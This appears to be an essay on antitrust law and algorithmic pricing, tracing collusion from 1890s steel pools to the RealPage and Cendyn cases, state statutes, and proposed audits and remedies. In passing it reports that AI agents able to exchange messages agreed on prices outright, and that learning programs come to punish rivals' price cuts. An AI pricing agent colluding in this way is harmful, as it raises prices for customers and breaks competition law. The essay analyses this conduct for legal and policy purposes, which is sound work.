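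*Addyston Pipe and Steel Co. v. United States* (1899) concerned the cast-iron pipe makers who auctioned jobs among themselves and then submitted sham bids. They too said that their prices were reasonable, but William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, doubted it. By his figures, a foundry in Chattanooga could have delivered pipe to Atlanta for $17 or $18 a ton at a reasonable profit, but the association's rules didn't let it bid below $24.25. Taft held that reasonable prices would not have been a defence anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld his ruling for sales between states.

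At the Gary dinners, steel executives told each other what they intended to charge, but they had no written agreement like the railways' or detailed rules like the pipe makers'. Gary designed the dinners around his belief that an illegal agreement required an exchange of promises. In a letter to the Attorney General in February 1908, three months after the first dinner, he wrote that the producers were content to limit their business to their share of capacity, and that they had managed this by meeting often, "without making any agreements of any kind" (quoted in Page). A 1916 government report confirms that legal difficulties had discouraged written pools, so firms turned to gentlemen's agreements.

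Gary's theory failed in court. The government sued to break up U.S. Steel in 1911, and in 1915 all four trial judges found that the dinners had been unlawful when they took place. The absence of a penalty did not help the company. Judge Woolley called the dinners "pools without penalties", and the House committee's accountant had already noted that the producers could not lawfully have enforced a penalty anyway.

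The Supreme Court still refused in 1920 to dissolve the company. Justice McKenna wrote that the pools and dinners were all, "it may be, violations of the law", but had ended nine months before the suit with no sign that they would resume. Page treats this as a holding that the dinners were price fixing. McKenna's wording is less definite, although he later calls them "illegal practices". The trial judges' finding is the clearer authority. The government had sued to break up the company for monopolising steel, and the courts took the company's need for the dinners as a sign that it had no monopoly.

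### When parallel prices count as an agreement

Gary's guests at least met in a room. In later cases the courts had to decide how much less than that would do.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the most favorable precedent for plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and to stop them showing its films in double bills. The letter named all eight as recipients, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. They largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy even though nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. It was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and then took part.

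The Court set a limit in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), where it held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Distributors had all refused to supply newly released films to a suburban cinema near Baltimore, and a jury accepted that each had its own commercial reasons. The Court upheld the verdict, writing that "conscious parallelism", the legal term for rivals matching each other's conduct by watching one another, had not yet "read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it applied the same rule at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers alleged that regional companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Court dismissed the complaint because it described parallel behaviour without facts that plausibly suggested an agreement.

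A plaintiff may need a company's internal documents to show that there was an agreement, but can usually demand them only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

Plaintiffs therefore rely on "plus factors". In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about casino hotels, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the seller's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court concedes that the first two may add little when there are only a few sellers. Sellers who collude tacitly have the same motive and show the same restraint as sellers who have talked.

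The third kind of evidence is therefore often decisive. Courts look for shared confidential information, a common plan, or a sudden change in how an industry does business.

Courts also have a practical reason not to prohibit conscious parallelism. Donald Turner, a Harvard professor who later headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order a seller to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting a price. The court might instead have to specify the right price, which would make judges price regulators.

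### Competitors who use the same software

Shared pricing software is one vendor's program that several competitors use. The best-known American vendor is RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on its settlement with RealPage describes how the main product works. The program takes applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a particular apartment, and two others predict how likely existing tenants are to renew. The program uses these predictions and the state of the building to recommend a rent for each type of apartment.

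The government objected that these calculations drew on competing landlords' confidential data. It also alleged that built-in rules called guardrails overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategy at meetings RealPage held for its users. Much of this resembles the practices of the steel producers, whose pool commissioners circulated a compilation of members' monthly reports.

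Confidential data matters because it helps competitors detect secret price cuts, a problem Stigler analyzed in 1964. An advertised rent does not show how many tenants got a free month or how many apartments will be empty in the spring. A landlord who knows these things about the building next door can tell a secret discount from weak demand. But better information can also make undercutting more tempting, because it shows when a price cut would win the most customers.

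Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied whether such software raises rents in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). Buildings that adopted it raised rents more than others in booms and cut them more in busts, as one would expect if the software forecast demand better. Better forecasting alone could benefit some tenants. But the researchers compared two economic models of the adopters' rents, one in which each landlord maximised its own profit and one in which adopters also took account of each other's profits. The second model fitted better, and they estimated that the behaviour it describes raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment.

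This is evidence of coordinated prices if the model of demand is about right. It cannot show an agreement in the legal sense, because the rents could look the same whether the landlords had reached an understanding or had each bought a program that happened to produce this result.

### One vendor, two appeals courts

Two appeals courts have considered cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, and reached different results. Each court was deciding only whether a complaint could proceed, so it assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

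| | Las Vegas (August 2025) | Atlantic City (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim before the appeals court | The separate software licences together raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Did the plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data? | No | Yes |
| Result | Dismissed | Allowed to proceed |

In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the plaintiffs first alleged a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the software company was the hub, each hotel's licence was a spoke, and an agreement among the hotels was the rim. The district court found no facts suggesting that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the plaintiffs abandoned that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the licences were themselves agreements, and that prices had risen after the hotels signed them.

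The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument. A licence obliges a hotel to pay for software and the vendor to supply it, but it does not restrict what the hotel may charge for a room. The judges compared Cendyn to a market-research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling late check-outs, but they would still compete for customers.

The comparison works if the program advises each hotel separately, but less well if one program sets prices for several hotels and bases each price partly on what it is about to charge at a nearby competitor. The judges left much of that question open. They said their analysis might change if the vendor shared confidential information, and that an agreement among hotels to follow its advice would be illegal even if the advice were not binding. They did not decide whether a hotel restrains trade by handing over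 binding control of its prices.

In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs alleged that each casino hotel continuously supplied unpublished prices and occupancy figures to the program, which combined them with competitors' figures to recommend rates. The hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Staff needed special permission to override one, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them, so room revenue would have risen by about 19 percent.

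The district court had also found no rim in this case, partly because the hotels had signed up at different times over a fourteen-year period. The Third Circuit reversed. It said the plaintiffs were not claiming that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software, and that hotels that joined at different times could still have begun coordinating later. It also rejected the argument that the hotels were free to ignore the software's advice, because competitors fix a price when they agree on it, even if some later depart from it. It thought the district court was wrong to expect the plaintiffs to explain how secret software worked before they had been allowed to examine it.

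The judges gave weight to the fact that a casino hotel loses gamblers when rooms are empty, so it has more reason than an ordinary hotel to cut its rates when occupancy falls. They inferred that the hotels kept rates up because each knew the others would not undercut it, and added that they could "think of no other explanation". That goes too far, because a casino might also keep its rates up if it expects every competitor to match a cut, which is ordinary conscious parallelism. The allegation that the hotels knowingly pooled their data is stronger support for the ruling.

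The opinion ends with a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob is not allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. This test counts against the steel pools' commissioners but not against a program that reads only posted prices.

Lawyers disagree about how far the courts conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could interest the Supreme Court. Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that a complaint can survive only if it alleges that competitors pooled sensitive data. The second reading fits the opinions better. The Ninth Circuit judges never ruled on a pooling claim, and they said data sharing might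 have changed their decision. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026, three months before the Atlantic City ruling.

In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute argues that the Las Vegas ruling creates a class of agreements exempt from the rule of reason, contrary to a 1918 Supreme Court decision. The institute fears that vendors could then help competitors raise prices without courts weighing the harm. The judges, however, said that on the plaintiffs' logic, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter.

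The American antitrust agencies have pressed a theory closer to *Interstate Circuit*. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) explains their argument that a vendor's proposal for joint action can be an invitation, which competitors accept by signing up, without needing to contact each other. The theory seems sound if the vendor proposes joint action, rather than only promising better forecasts, and each customer knows that others are receiving the same proposal.

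### What RealPage agreed to

The government's case against RealPage produced no ruling on these theories because the company settled in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement by May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

Under the settlement, RealPage's program may generally use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train the models behind the program on confidential data from competing landlords, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. The main models also may not use location data more detailed than the state.

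Other terms bar RealPage from obstructing landlords who want to reject the program's recommendations and from arranging discussions of pricing strategy among landlords. Any limit on how fast the program raises rents must apply equally to how fast it lowers them, and each landlord must choose the limits individually. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

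These terms would stop the program from passing on a competitor's secret discount, but a landlord's program could still read advertised rents and react to them, which is all the Q-learning programs in the simulations did.

In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a manager of more than 240,000 apartments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) argues that a landlord agrees with RealPage to align its prices with those of its competitors when it adopts and uses the software while understanding its likely effect. This theory does not require an agreement among the landlords themselves. A settlement leaves it untested, and it is hard to reconcile with the Las Vegas ruling, in which the judges found that separate software licences did not restrain trade. But the government also alleges that Willow Bridge and its competitors shared confidential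 data, which the Las Vegas plaintiffs did not allege.

### A firm that tells its agent to avoid price wars

Suppose two hotels each use a language-model pricing agent. The first hotel tells its agent to avoid price wars. The second gives its own agent the same instruction without knowing what the first did, and both keep their prices high.

Under *Theatre Enterprises* this is lawful, because each hotel has made its own decision and antitrust law does not oblige a seller to start a price war. Even an incriminating document might not change the result. In a case over text-message prices, a T-Mobile executive had called a price increase "colusive" [sic] and opportunistic in an email, but a federal appeals court ruled for the phone companies in 2015. Judge Richard Posner, who had once argued that the Sherman Act should cover tacit collusion, explained that the executive could have meant tacit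 collusion, which is not illegal.

A software vendor's statements about pricing are stronger evidence of an agreement when competitors hear them together. The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" and that the company led discussions with hotel managers on raising revenue while avoiding price wars. The judges treated this as evidence of a common plan.

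A vendor might also build the instruction into every copy of its agent. Hotels that did not know about the instruction would not have agreed to anything with each other. If the vendor advertised that competitors' agents would hold back too, and the hotels signed up for that reason, the case would be much more like that of the letter to the eight film distributors.

However, investigators could not rely on finding an incriminating phrase. Fish and colleagues gave their agents a cautious instruction that did not mention price wars, and almost any business might have written it.

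Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act can also reach a firm acting alone, because it forbids "unfair methods of competition" without requiring an agreement. Only the commission can enforce it. The commission has used it against Amazon over Project Nessie, a program that allegedly raised prices where it predicted that other online shops would follow. Sethi notes in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that the claim survived a motion to dismiss, but that the judge treated it as one firm's conduct, so the commission must show anticompetitive intent. It might not be able to show that intent for a hotel that wanted only to protect its margins.

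### Agents that share nothing

Antitrust law has the most difficulty reaching firms whose pricing programs were trained separately, with no common vendor, no pooled data and no messages between them. Each firm may not know that the other uses such a program. Most scholars have concluded that these firms have no agreement, and one of them, Salil Mehra, has called the agreement requirement a "crack" in the Sherman Act.

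Programs that can send messages, however, can agree on prices outright, as Anthropic's agents did. A court would still have to decide whether a program's agreement counts as its firm's. A firm probably couldn't escape liability just because its software made the agreement, but a manager who neither intended nor knew of the messages should at least be safe from prison, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases since 1978.

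Sethi argues that Section 1 covers even pricing programs that don't communicate with each other. Tacit collusion harms customers in the same way as a cartel, so its legality needs an explanation, and Sethi's is that courts could do harm by mistake. Parallel prices may result from coordination or just a shared rise in costs, and a court can't tell which. Finding a remedy is also difficult, which was Turner's concern. A judge would have to regulate prices or restrict their publication, and either could do more harm than good.

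Sethi argues that algorithms remove both difficulties, because a court can examine a program more directly than an executive's mind and can forbid a collusive design without setting anyone's price. Choosing such a design is then the extra fact that turns lawful parallel pricing into a "tacit agreement", Sethi's term for coordination that relies on an avoidable and harmful practice even though nobody exchanged promises. The article proposes a separate test for each kind of case.

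| Kind of program | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Programmers write rules that follow or punish competitors | Experts read the code for such rules |
| Separate programs learn by themselves | Experts run the program in a simulated market and look for reward and punishment |
| Competitors share one vendor's program | Economists check whether users' average prices rise as more competitors adopt it |

The first test is the most practical, because code containing the rule "match any price cut" is easy to recognise. But the test may cover too much conduct, since a shop that promises to match its competitors' prices follows the same rule.

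The simulation results make Sethi's test look less reliable for learning programs than the article suggests. Q-learning programs coordinate badly with competitors they weren't trained with, so a laboratory that paired a program with the wrong competitor could clear it. Cutting prices after a competitor does is also an ambiguous sign of coordination, since trained programs tend to cut their prices after a competitor raises its price too. Programs that charge too much because their estimates of demand are wrong would pass the test, since they don't retaliate against price cuts.

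The test for shared software is closer to the existing evidence. Economists would have to separate the effect of adopting the software from that of a booming housing market, which may itself lead landlords to buy it. Calder-Wang and Kim's study shows this is possible, though it requires a lot of data and some contestable assumptions.

The legal objection is more basic. Even if Sethi is right about why courts tolerate tacit collusion, and algorithms remove those reasons, the statute still requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The Supreme Court has said repeatedly that conscious parallelism is not one. Courts describe the missing element as a meeting of minds or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two firms that each bought a pricing program without knowing about the other's have no common scheme. A judge could therefore accept the whole economic argument and conclude that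 Congress should change the law.

Sethi replies that courts have never applied those phrases consistently. In Sethi's view, joint decisions, confidential information and shared intent are neither necessary nor sufficient for an illegal agreement, and a court that insists on them loses sight of the harm the law exists to prevent. *Interstate Circuit* partly supports this view, since the distributors made no promises to each other. But each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others, whereas the owners of separately trained programs may not know of any such dependence.

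The argument is more persuasive against the distinction American courts now seem to be drawing, based on whether firms pool confidential data. In the simulations, programs reached high prices using only public prices, so this distinction can miss harm to customers. It does give firms a rule they can follow, because a firm knows whether it sends its data to a vendor. The firm may not know, or be able to find out easily, whether the program it bought will learn to punish a price cut.

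### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law appears broader, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined concerted practices as coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation.

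The Gary dinners would easily fall under this rule, and Gary's distinction between promises and information would have helped him very little. A producer who tells his competitors what he intends to charge reduces their uncertainty, and the EU Court of Justice presumes that competitors who hear it and stay in business take it into account. The court held in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough.

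The court has also ruled on a case in which Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking platform called Eturas. The platform's administrator sent the agencies a message announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts. The system then applied the cap automatically, though an agency could take extra steps to give a larger discount. In 2016 the court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they objected publicly, reported it to the authorities or offered other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as regularly giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. The Atlantic City hotels were in a similar position because they too could override their system, but no one announced a common price to them.

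EU competition law still requires some kind of contact between firms. The European Court of Justice said in 1975 that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' actual or expected conduct, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact aimed at influencing each other. This rule would protect a hotel that privately tells its agent to avoid price wars, and probably firms whose pricing programs were trained separately. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines hold a firm responsible for its algorithm much as for an employee, but that only settles who is responsible once there has been a concerted practice.

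Parallel prices can be evidence of contact between firms, but the court limited this in a 1993 case about wood pulp producers who announced their prices in advance. It held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and it accepted that the structure of the market might explain the prices. A firm accused of secret contact with a competitor could now cite the experiment by Calvano and colleagues to support another explanation, that its software might have learned to charge the high price without any contact.

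## Which remedies fit which mechanism?

No single remedy stops every way pricing software can raise prices. The new American statutes mostly target competitors who share a vendor, so they do little about programs trained separately. A ban on retaliation would cover some of those programs, but not sellers whose prices are high because they have misjudged demand.

| Remedy | What it interrupts | What it misses |
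|---|---|---|
| Laws on shared software | Pooled data and common recommendations | Most programs trained separately on public prices |
| Ban on rules that punish price cuts | Retaliation | High prices that no punishment supports |
| Audits of a seller's own records | Passing up profit that another price would have earned | Sellers with little data or inflated cost figures |
| Limits on price changes or on what sellers see | Long training and close monitoring | Misjudged demand, which hidden prices can make worse |
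| Platform rules that reward price cuts | The advantage of keeping prices high together | Markets without a platform |
| Merger control | A fall in the number of sellers | Markets that already have few sellers |

### Laws on shared software

| Law | In force | Industry | Data covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | 1 January 2026 | Any | Public and private |
| New York, section 340-b | 15 December 2025, but partly blocked | Rental housing | Public and private |
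| Connecticut, HB 8002 | 1 January 2026 | Rental housing | Private only |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Not until 1 July 2027 | Rental housing | Private only |

California's law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy (GovBuddy, *AB 325*, 2025). It also forbids coercing anyone to adopt a price the algorithm recommends, even if competitors have not conspired. Legislators added the coercion wording after businesses raised concerns, according to the office of Aguiar-Curry, the bill's author (2025).

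The law doesn't define coercion, so a vendor that scores hotels on how often they reject its advice, as Cendyn allegedly did, might be coercing them or only reporting to them. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) warns of legal uncertainty for companies that distribute or use pricing algorithms.

A commentary published on Mondaq suggests that the law may add little, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Its rule on complaints could matter more. A plaintiff must still describe a plausible conspiracy, but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The rule applies to every claim under the state's antitrust law, and it could help plaintiffs get far enough in a case to obtain a company's internal documents.

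The main gap is that the law does not affect firms using their own pricing software, according to a legislative staff analysis cited in Bloomberg Government's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

New York's law may reach further. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law forbids vendors to help landlords avoid competing, and forbids landlords to follow such recommendations knowingly or recklessly. Read literally, the definition could cover a landlord's own program that reads competitors' advertised rents. But "from two or more" landlords could mean that the landlords must supply the data themselves.

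A federal judge blocked the provision on landlords on 29 September 2026. The court treated RealPage's recommendations as commercial speech, so the state had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose (Devlin 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). The judge called the decision a "close call" and thought RealPage only "marginally" likely to win (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The state has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*).

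Connecticut's law applies only to software that processes competitors' nonpublic data, which presumably makes it easier to defend. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law's maximum civil fine for a company is $1 million. If the software raises rent by $25 a month per apartment, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, a landlord with 10,000 apartments gains $3 million a year. The fine alone would not deter that landlord, though private lawsuits might.

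New Jersey's law is similar but gives landlords until July 2027 to adjust, according to Day Pitney's *New Jersey Enacts FAIR Act to Prohibit Algorithmic Rent-Setting Practices* (2026). Shelterforce (2025) counted eight cities that passed such laws in roughly the first half of 2025, including Seattle, San Diego and Minneapolis. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that fragmented, vague legislation leaves platforms and users unsure what is legal. Their objection seems fair for California's coercion rule, but less so for a ban on using private data.

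### Laws on personalised prices

Other recent laws address sellers that use personal data to charge each customer a different price. New York requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price this way, and a federal court dismissed a challenge to that requirement in October 2025, according to Orrick's *U.S. SDNY dismisses lawsuit challenging New York algorithmic pricing disclosure law* (2025). New Jersey banned the practice in July 2026 and put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

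Personalising prices requires no coordination between firms, and firms can collude while charging every customer the same price. A ban on personalised prices therefore doesn't address collusion, and could make it easier. The secret discounts Stigler described were personalised prices, and they undermined collusion because rivals couldn't see them. If every customer must get the posted price, a competitor's program only has to track that price. No study described here measures this effect, so it is a possible drawback to investigate rather than a reason to reject these laws.

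### Banning rules that punish price cuts

In the 2018 article that discusses the two booksellers, Harrington proposed making it illegal, even without an agreement between firms, to use pricing rules that reward a competitor for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Like Sethi's tests, the proposal relies on a program's strategy being easier to inspect than a manager's.

Regulators would first need to know which properties to ban. Harrington suggested a research programme with three steps:

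1. Run learning programs in simulated markets until some reach high prices and others reach competitive ones.
2. Compare the resulting rules to find properties that only the high-price ones have.
3. Prevent the programs from learning rules with those properties, then see whether prices fall and whether useful pricing behaviour disappears too.

An investigator could then read a firm's code, or feed the program invented price histories and record its responses.

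A punishment can be hard to tell from ordinary competition. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, after one program undercut its competitor, the competitor cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Suppose the first program had gone down to 1.62. By the market's demand formula, the most profitable reply to a seller that stays at 1.62 is also about 1.54, so a fully competitive program would respond in the same way.

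The two programs differ in how they price before the cut. When its competitor charged 1.78, the trained program also charged 1.78, whereas a competitive program would have charged about 1.61. A test therefore has to show that the program passed up the immediate gain from undercutting its competitor, and how it reacted when its competitor undercut it.

The number of situations to check can also be very large. The standard experiment has only 225, which an investigator can check one by one, but four sellers with 100 prices each create 100 million. A language-model agent reads ordinary text, and small changes in its instructions can change its prices, so no list of situations would be complete. A program that keeps learning may learn a forbidden rule after it passes the test.

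A ban might work best if it limits what developers may build. In the simulations, programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits, and checking whether a program receives competitors' prices is fairly easy. But sellers that ignore those prices can still charge too much because they misjudge demand.

### Auditing the prices a seller actually charged

An audit examines only what a program has already done, so it doesn't require predicting the program's behaviour. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of whether a seller has roughly optimised its price, given the market it faced. The test uses regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by charging a different price.

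The simplest version compares the seller's profit with that of the best single fixed price, but this can miss overcharging. Suppose that half of a hotel's nights are busy and half are quiet, with these profits (invented figures):

| Room price | Busy night | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $9,000 | $0 |
| $150 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $80 | $6,000 | $4,000 |

The hotel charges $200 on busy nights and $80 on quiet ones, so it averages $6,500. It has no regret compared with the best fixed price, $150, which would average $5,500. But it would have averaged $7,000 by charging $150 every time it charged $200. The $500 difference is its calibrated regret, the same idea as the "swap regret" described earlier.

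The distinction matters because a competitor can manipulate a program into charging too much if the program only matches the best fixed price, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows.

To estimate regret, an auditor needs to know what the seller would have earned at other prices. The auditor can estimate this if the seller sometimes chooses its price at random and records the probabilities. If the seller had a one-in-ten chance of charging $7.50, the auditor counts each period at $7.50 ten times, to stand in for the nine in which the seller drew a different price.

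In the example market from the section on misjudged demand, both sellers charge $10 and earn $500 each. If one of them occasionally tries $7.50, its records will show an average profit of about $562.50 in those periods. It therefore gave up about $62.50 each time it charged $10, and it fails the test whether fear of retaliation or a bad demand estimate kept its price up.

Random demand makes the audit slow. Suppose profit per period has a standard deviation of $200 and the seller tries $7.50 in 1 percent of periods. Distinguishing a $62.50 gain from chance then takes about 41 trials, or 4,100 periods. With hourly prices, that is under six months. Detecting a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long, about 47 years.

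The original audit also required sellers to give every possible price some chance of being used. The 2025 version drops this requirement and instead assumes the highest regret that the data allow. If a seller earns $500 and the market has at most 150 customers, the seller need not test a price of $3, which could never earn more than $450. But the seller can't pass by never trying $7.50, because the auditor would then assume $7.50 might have earned much more.

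A seller could try to pass the audit by lying about its costs. In the example, production costs nothing, but if the seller claimed a cost of $5 a unit, $10 would look like its best reply to a competitor charging $10. An auditor would therefore have to check the accounts, as the nail pool's inspectors did. A simple audit could also fail a new shop that accepts low profits at first to win loyal customers.

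Hartline and colleagues say the 2025 audit suggests a per se rule, under which no proof of harm would be needed beyond a failed audit. That would be a large change in the law, because Charles Schwab would fail just for holding his rail price out of fear of a "steel war", and current law allows that. But the rule would answer part of Turner's objection, because the court would only have to find that the seller ignored a more profitable price, without naming the right one.

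### Slower, hidden and randomised prices

Regulators could also limit how often sellers change their prices. In 2011 Austria restricted petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. Such a rule does not slow retaliation, because sellers can cut prices to punish an undercutter as quickly as before.

Even a limit on all price changes would do little to stop two patient sellers from colluding. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the threat of a price war would deter a seller from undercutting unless it expected to go more than seven years without a response. With fifteen equal sellers, about nine months without a response would be enough to make undercutting worthwhile.

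A limit on how often prices can change would do more to slow learning. At one price a day, the 2020 programs would have needed more than 2,300 years to settle, but firms could train theirs in simulations first.

Hiding sellers' prices from their competitors would make price cuts harder to notice. This is difficult in public markets because a program can visit a competitor's website as a customer. Hiding prices would also remove the information that the sellers in Baek and colleagues' paper needed to estimate demand correctly.

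The continued random experiments described earlier are a better remedy for that mistake. They would also produce the records needed for an audit, but would not by themselves stop programs that have learned to retaliate.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by choosing which seller to show. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. Such rules could help buyers even when very patient sellers tried to collude. In simulations with Q-learning programs, however, large gains could require the platform to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally.

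The first section's example shows why favouring a past price cutter can help. Two sellers with a unit cost of 10 both charge 20 and earn 50 each. If the platform shows only the cheaper seller each period, a competitor can match a price cut and take back its half of the sales. If the platform instead shows only the seller who undercut until a competitor beats its price by at least 3, matching the cut is not enough to win those sales back.

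A seller can then cut its price to 13. Its competitor would have to charge 10 or less to replace it, and would earn nothing. The seller can sell 17 units at a margin of 3 indefinitely, earning 51 a period instead of the 50 it earned under collusion. However patient the seller is, it does better by cutting its price than by colluding. Buyers pay 13 instead of 20, which is still more than the competitive price of 10.

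The nail pool used prominence in the opposite way, paying wholesalers a rebate if they bought nothing from outsiders. A platform might do something similar if it earned more from high prices. In this example, a platform that takes a percentage of sales would gain from the price cut, since total sales rise from 200 to 221. If buyers were less price-sensitive, it could earn less, and regulators might then have to require such a rule.

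### Merger control and Section 5

Merger control works by keeping the number of sellers from falling. A merger that turns three equal sellers into two makes a high price easier to sustain, both in theory and in the Q-learning simulations. Agencies can also review mergers between software vendors, as the Justice Department did before RealPage bought Lease Rent Options, a major competing rent-setting product, in 2017. But merger control can't prevent pricing programs from coordinating in a market that has always had two sellers.

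In 1948 a federal appeals court upheld an order under Section 5 of the FTC Act against makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring. One charge, which did not depend on a conspiracy, was that each maker used the basing-point system knowing that the others did too. In 1984 another appeals court narrowed this approach in a case about petrol additives. Where there was no agreement, it required evidence such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent business reason. A firm that bought pricing software to save staff time would have an independent business reason, and might not know what software its competitors used.

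### Did the law turn the pools into mergers?

Steel shows that a remedy can have side effects. After the Supreme Court ruled against the railway association in 1897 and the pipe makers in 1899, manufacturers merged on a scale unprecedented in the United States. The economist Ralph Nelson counted 69 firms that disappeared into mergers in 1897, 303 in 1898 and 1,208 in 1899. The new steel companies included Federal Steel and American Steel and Wire, which both became part of U.S. Steel in 1901.

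Bittlingmayer (1985), in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?*, argues that antitrust law was an important cause of the wave. The courts had made price agreements dangerous, but mergers looked safe because the Supreme Court had refused in 1895 to undo purchases that gave one company nearly all of the country's sugar refining. Producers with high fixed costs still wanted to avoid price wars, so they merged. The pipe makers fit this account best. Four of the six defendants merged in 1898, the year Taft ruled against them, and all six were in one company by 1899.

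Lamoreaux, in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), gives more weight to excess capacity and depression. Producers had built large, expensive mills shortly before the panic of 1893, and demand then collapsed. When pools and gentlemen's agreements failed, they merged as a more reliable way to stop the price wars. This explains why mergers were common in industries with rapid growth, high fixed costs and uniform products.

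The dates of the steel pools support Lamoreaux. The nail, billet and rail pools had all collapsed by February 1897, a month before the railway ruling, so the law did not break them. It also did not stop the beam and rail makers from forming new pools afterwards.

It may still have influenced what other producers later did. A banker financing a combination in 1899 had good reason to prefer a merger to a pool that courts would not enforce and prosecutors could attack. Excess capacity seems to explain why steel producers wanted to end competition, and the law helps explain why so many of them merged to do so. The stock market's recovery after 1897 also made mergers easier to finance, so the timing does not clearly distinguish these causes.

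### How sellers might adapt

Landlords who can no longer share software could put their buildings under one management company. New York's definition of a coordinating function requires data from at least two landlords who share neither an owner nor a manager. A company that managed every large building in a neighbourhood could therefore set all their rents with one program without meeting that definition. The owners would not have to sell anything, so there might be no merger review. An agreement among them to hire the same manager in order to raise rents would still be illegal, but a tenant would have to prove it.

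Vendors could also stop recommending prices and sell only information. Connecticut's law exempts reports that publish existing rents in aggregate without recommending new ones. The steel producers made a similar change when they replaced some pools with "statistical associations", whose members still agreed on what to charge. Averages reveal less than the steel reports did because they can hide one landlord's discount, but an average of only three or four buildings hides very little.
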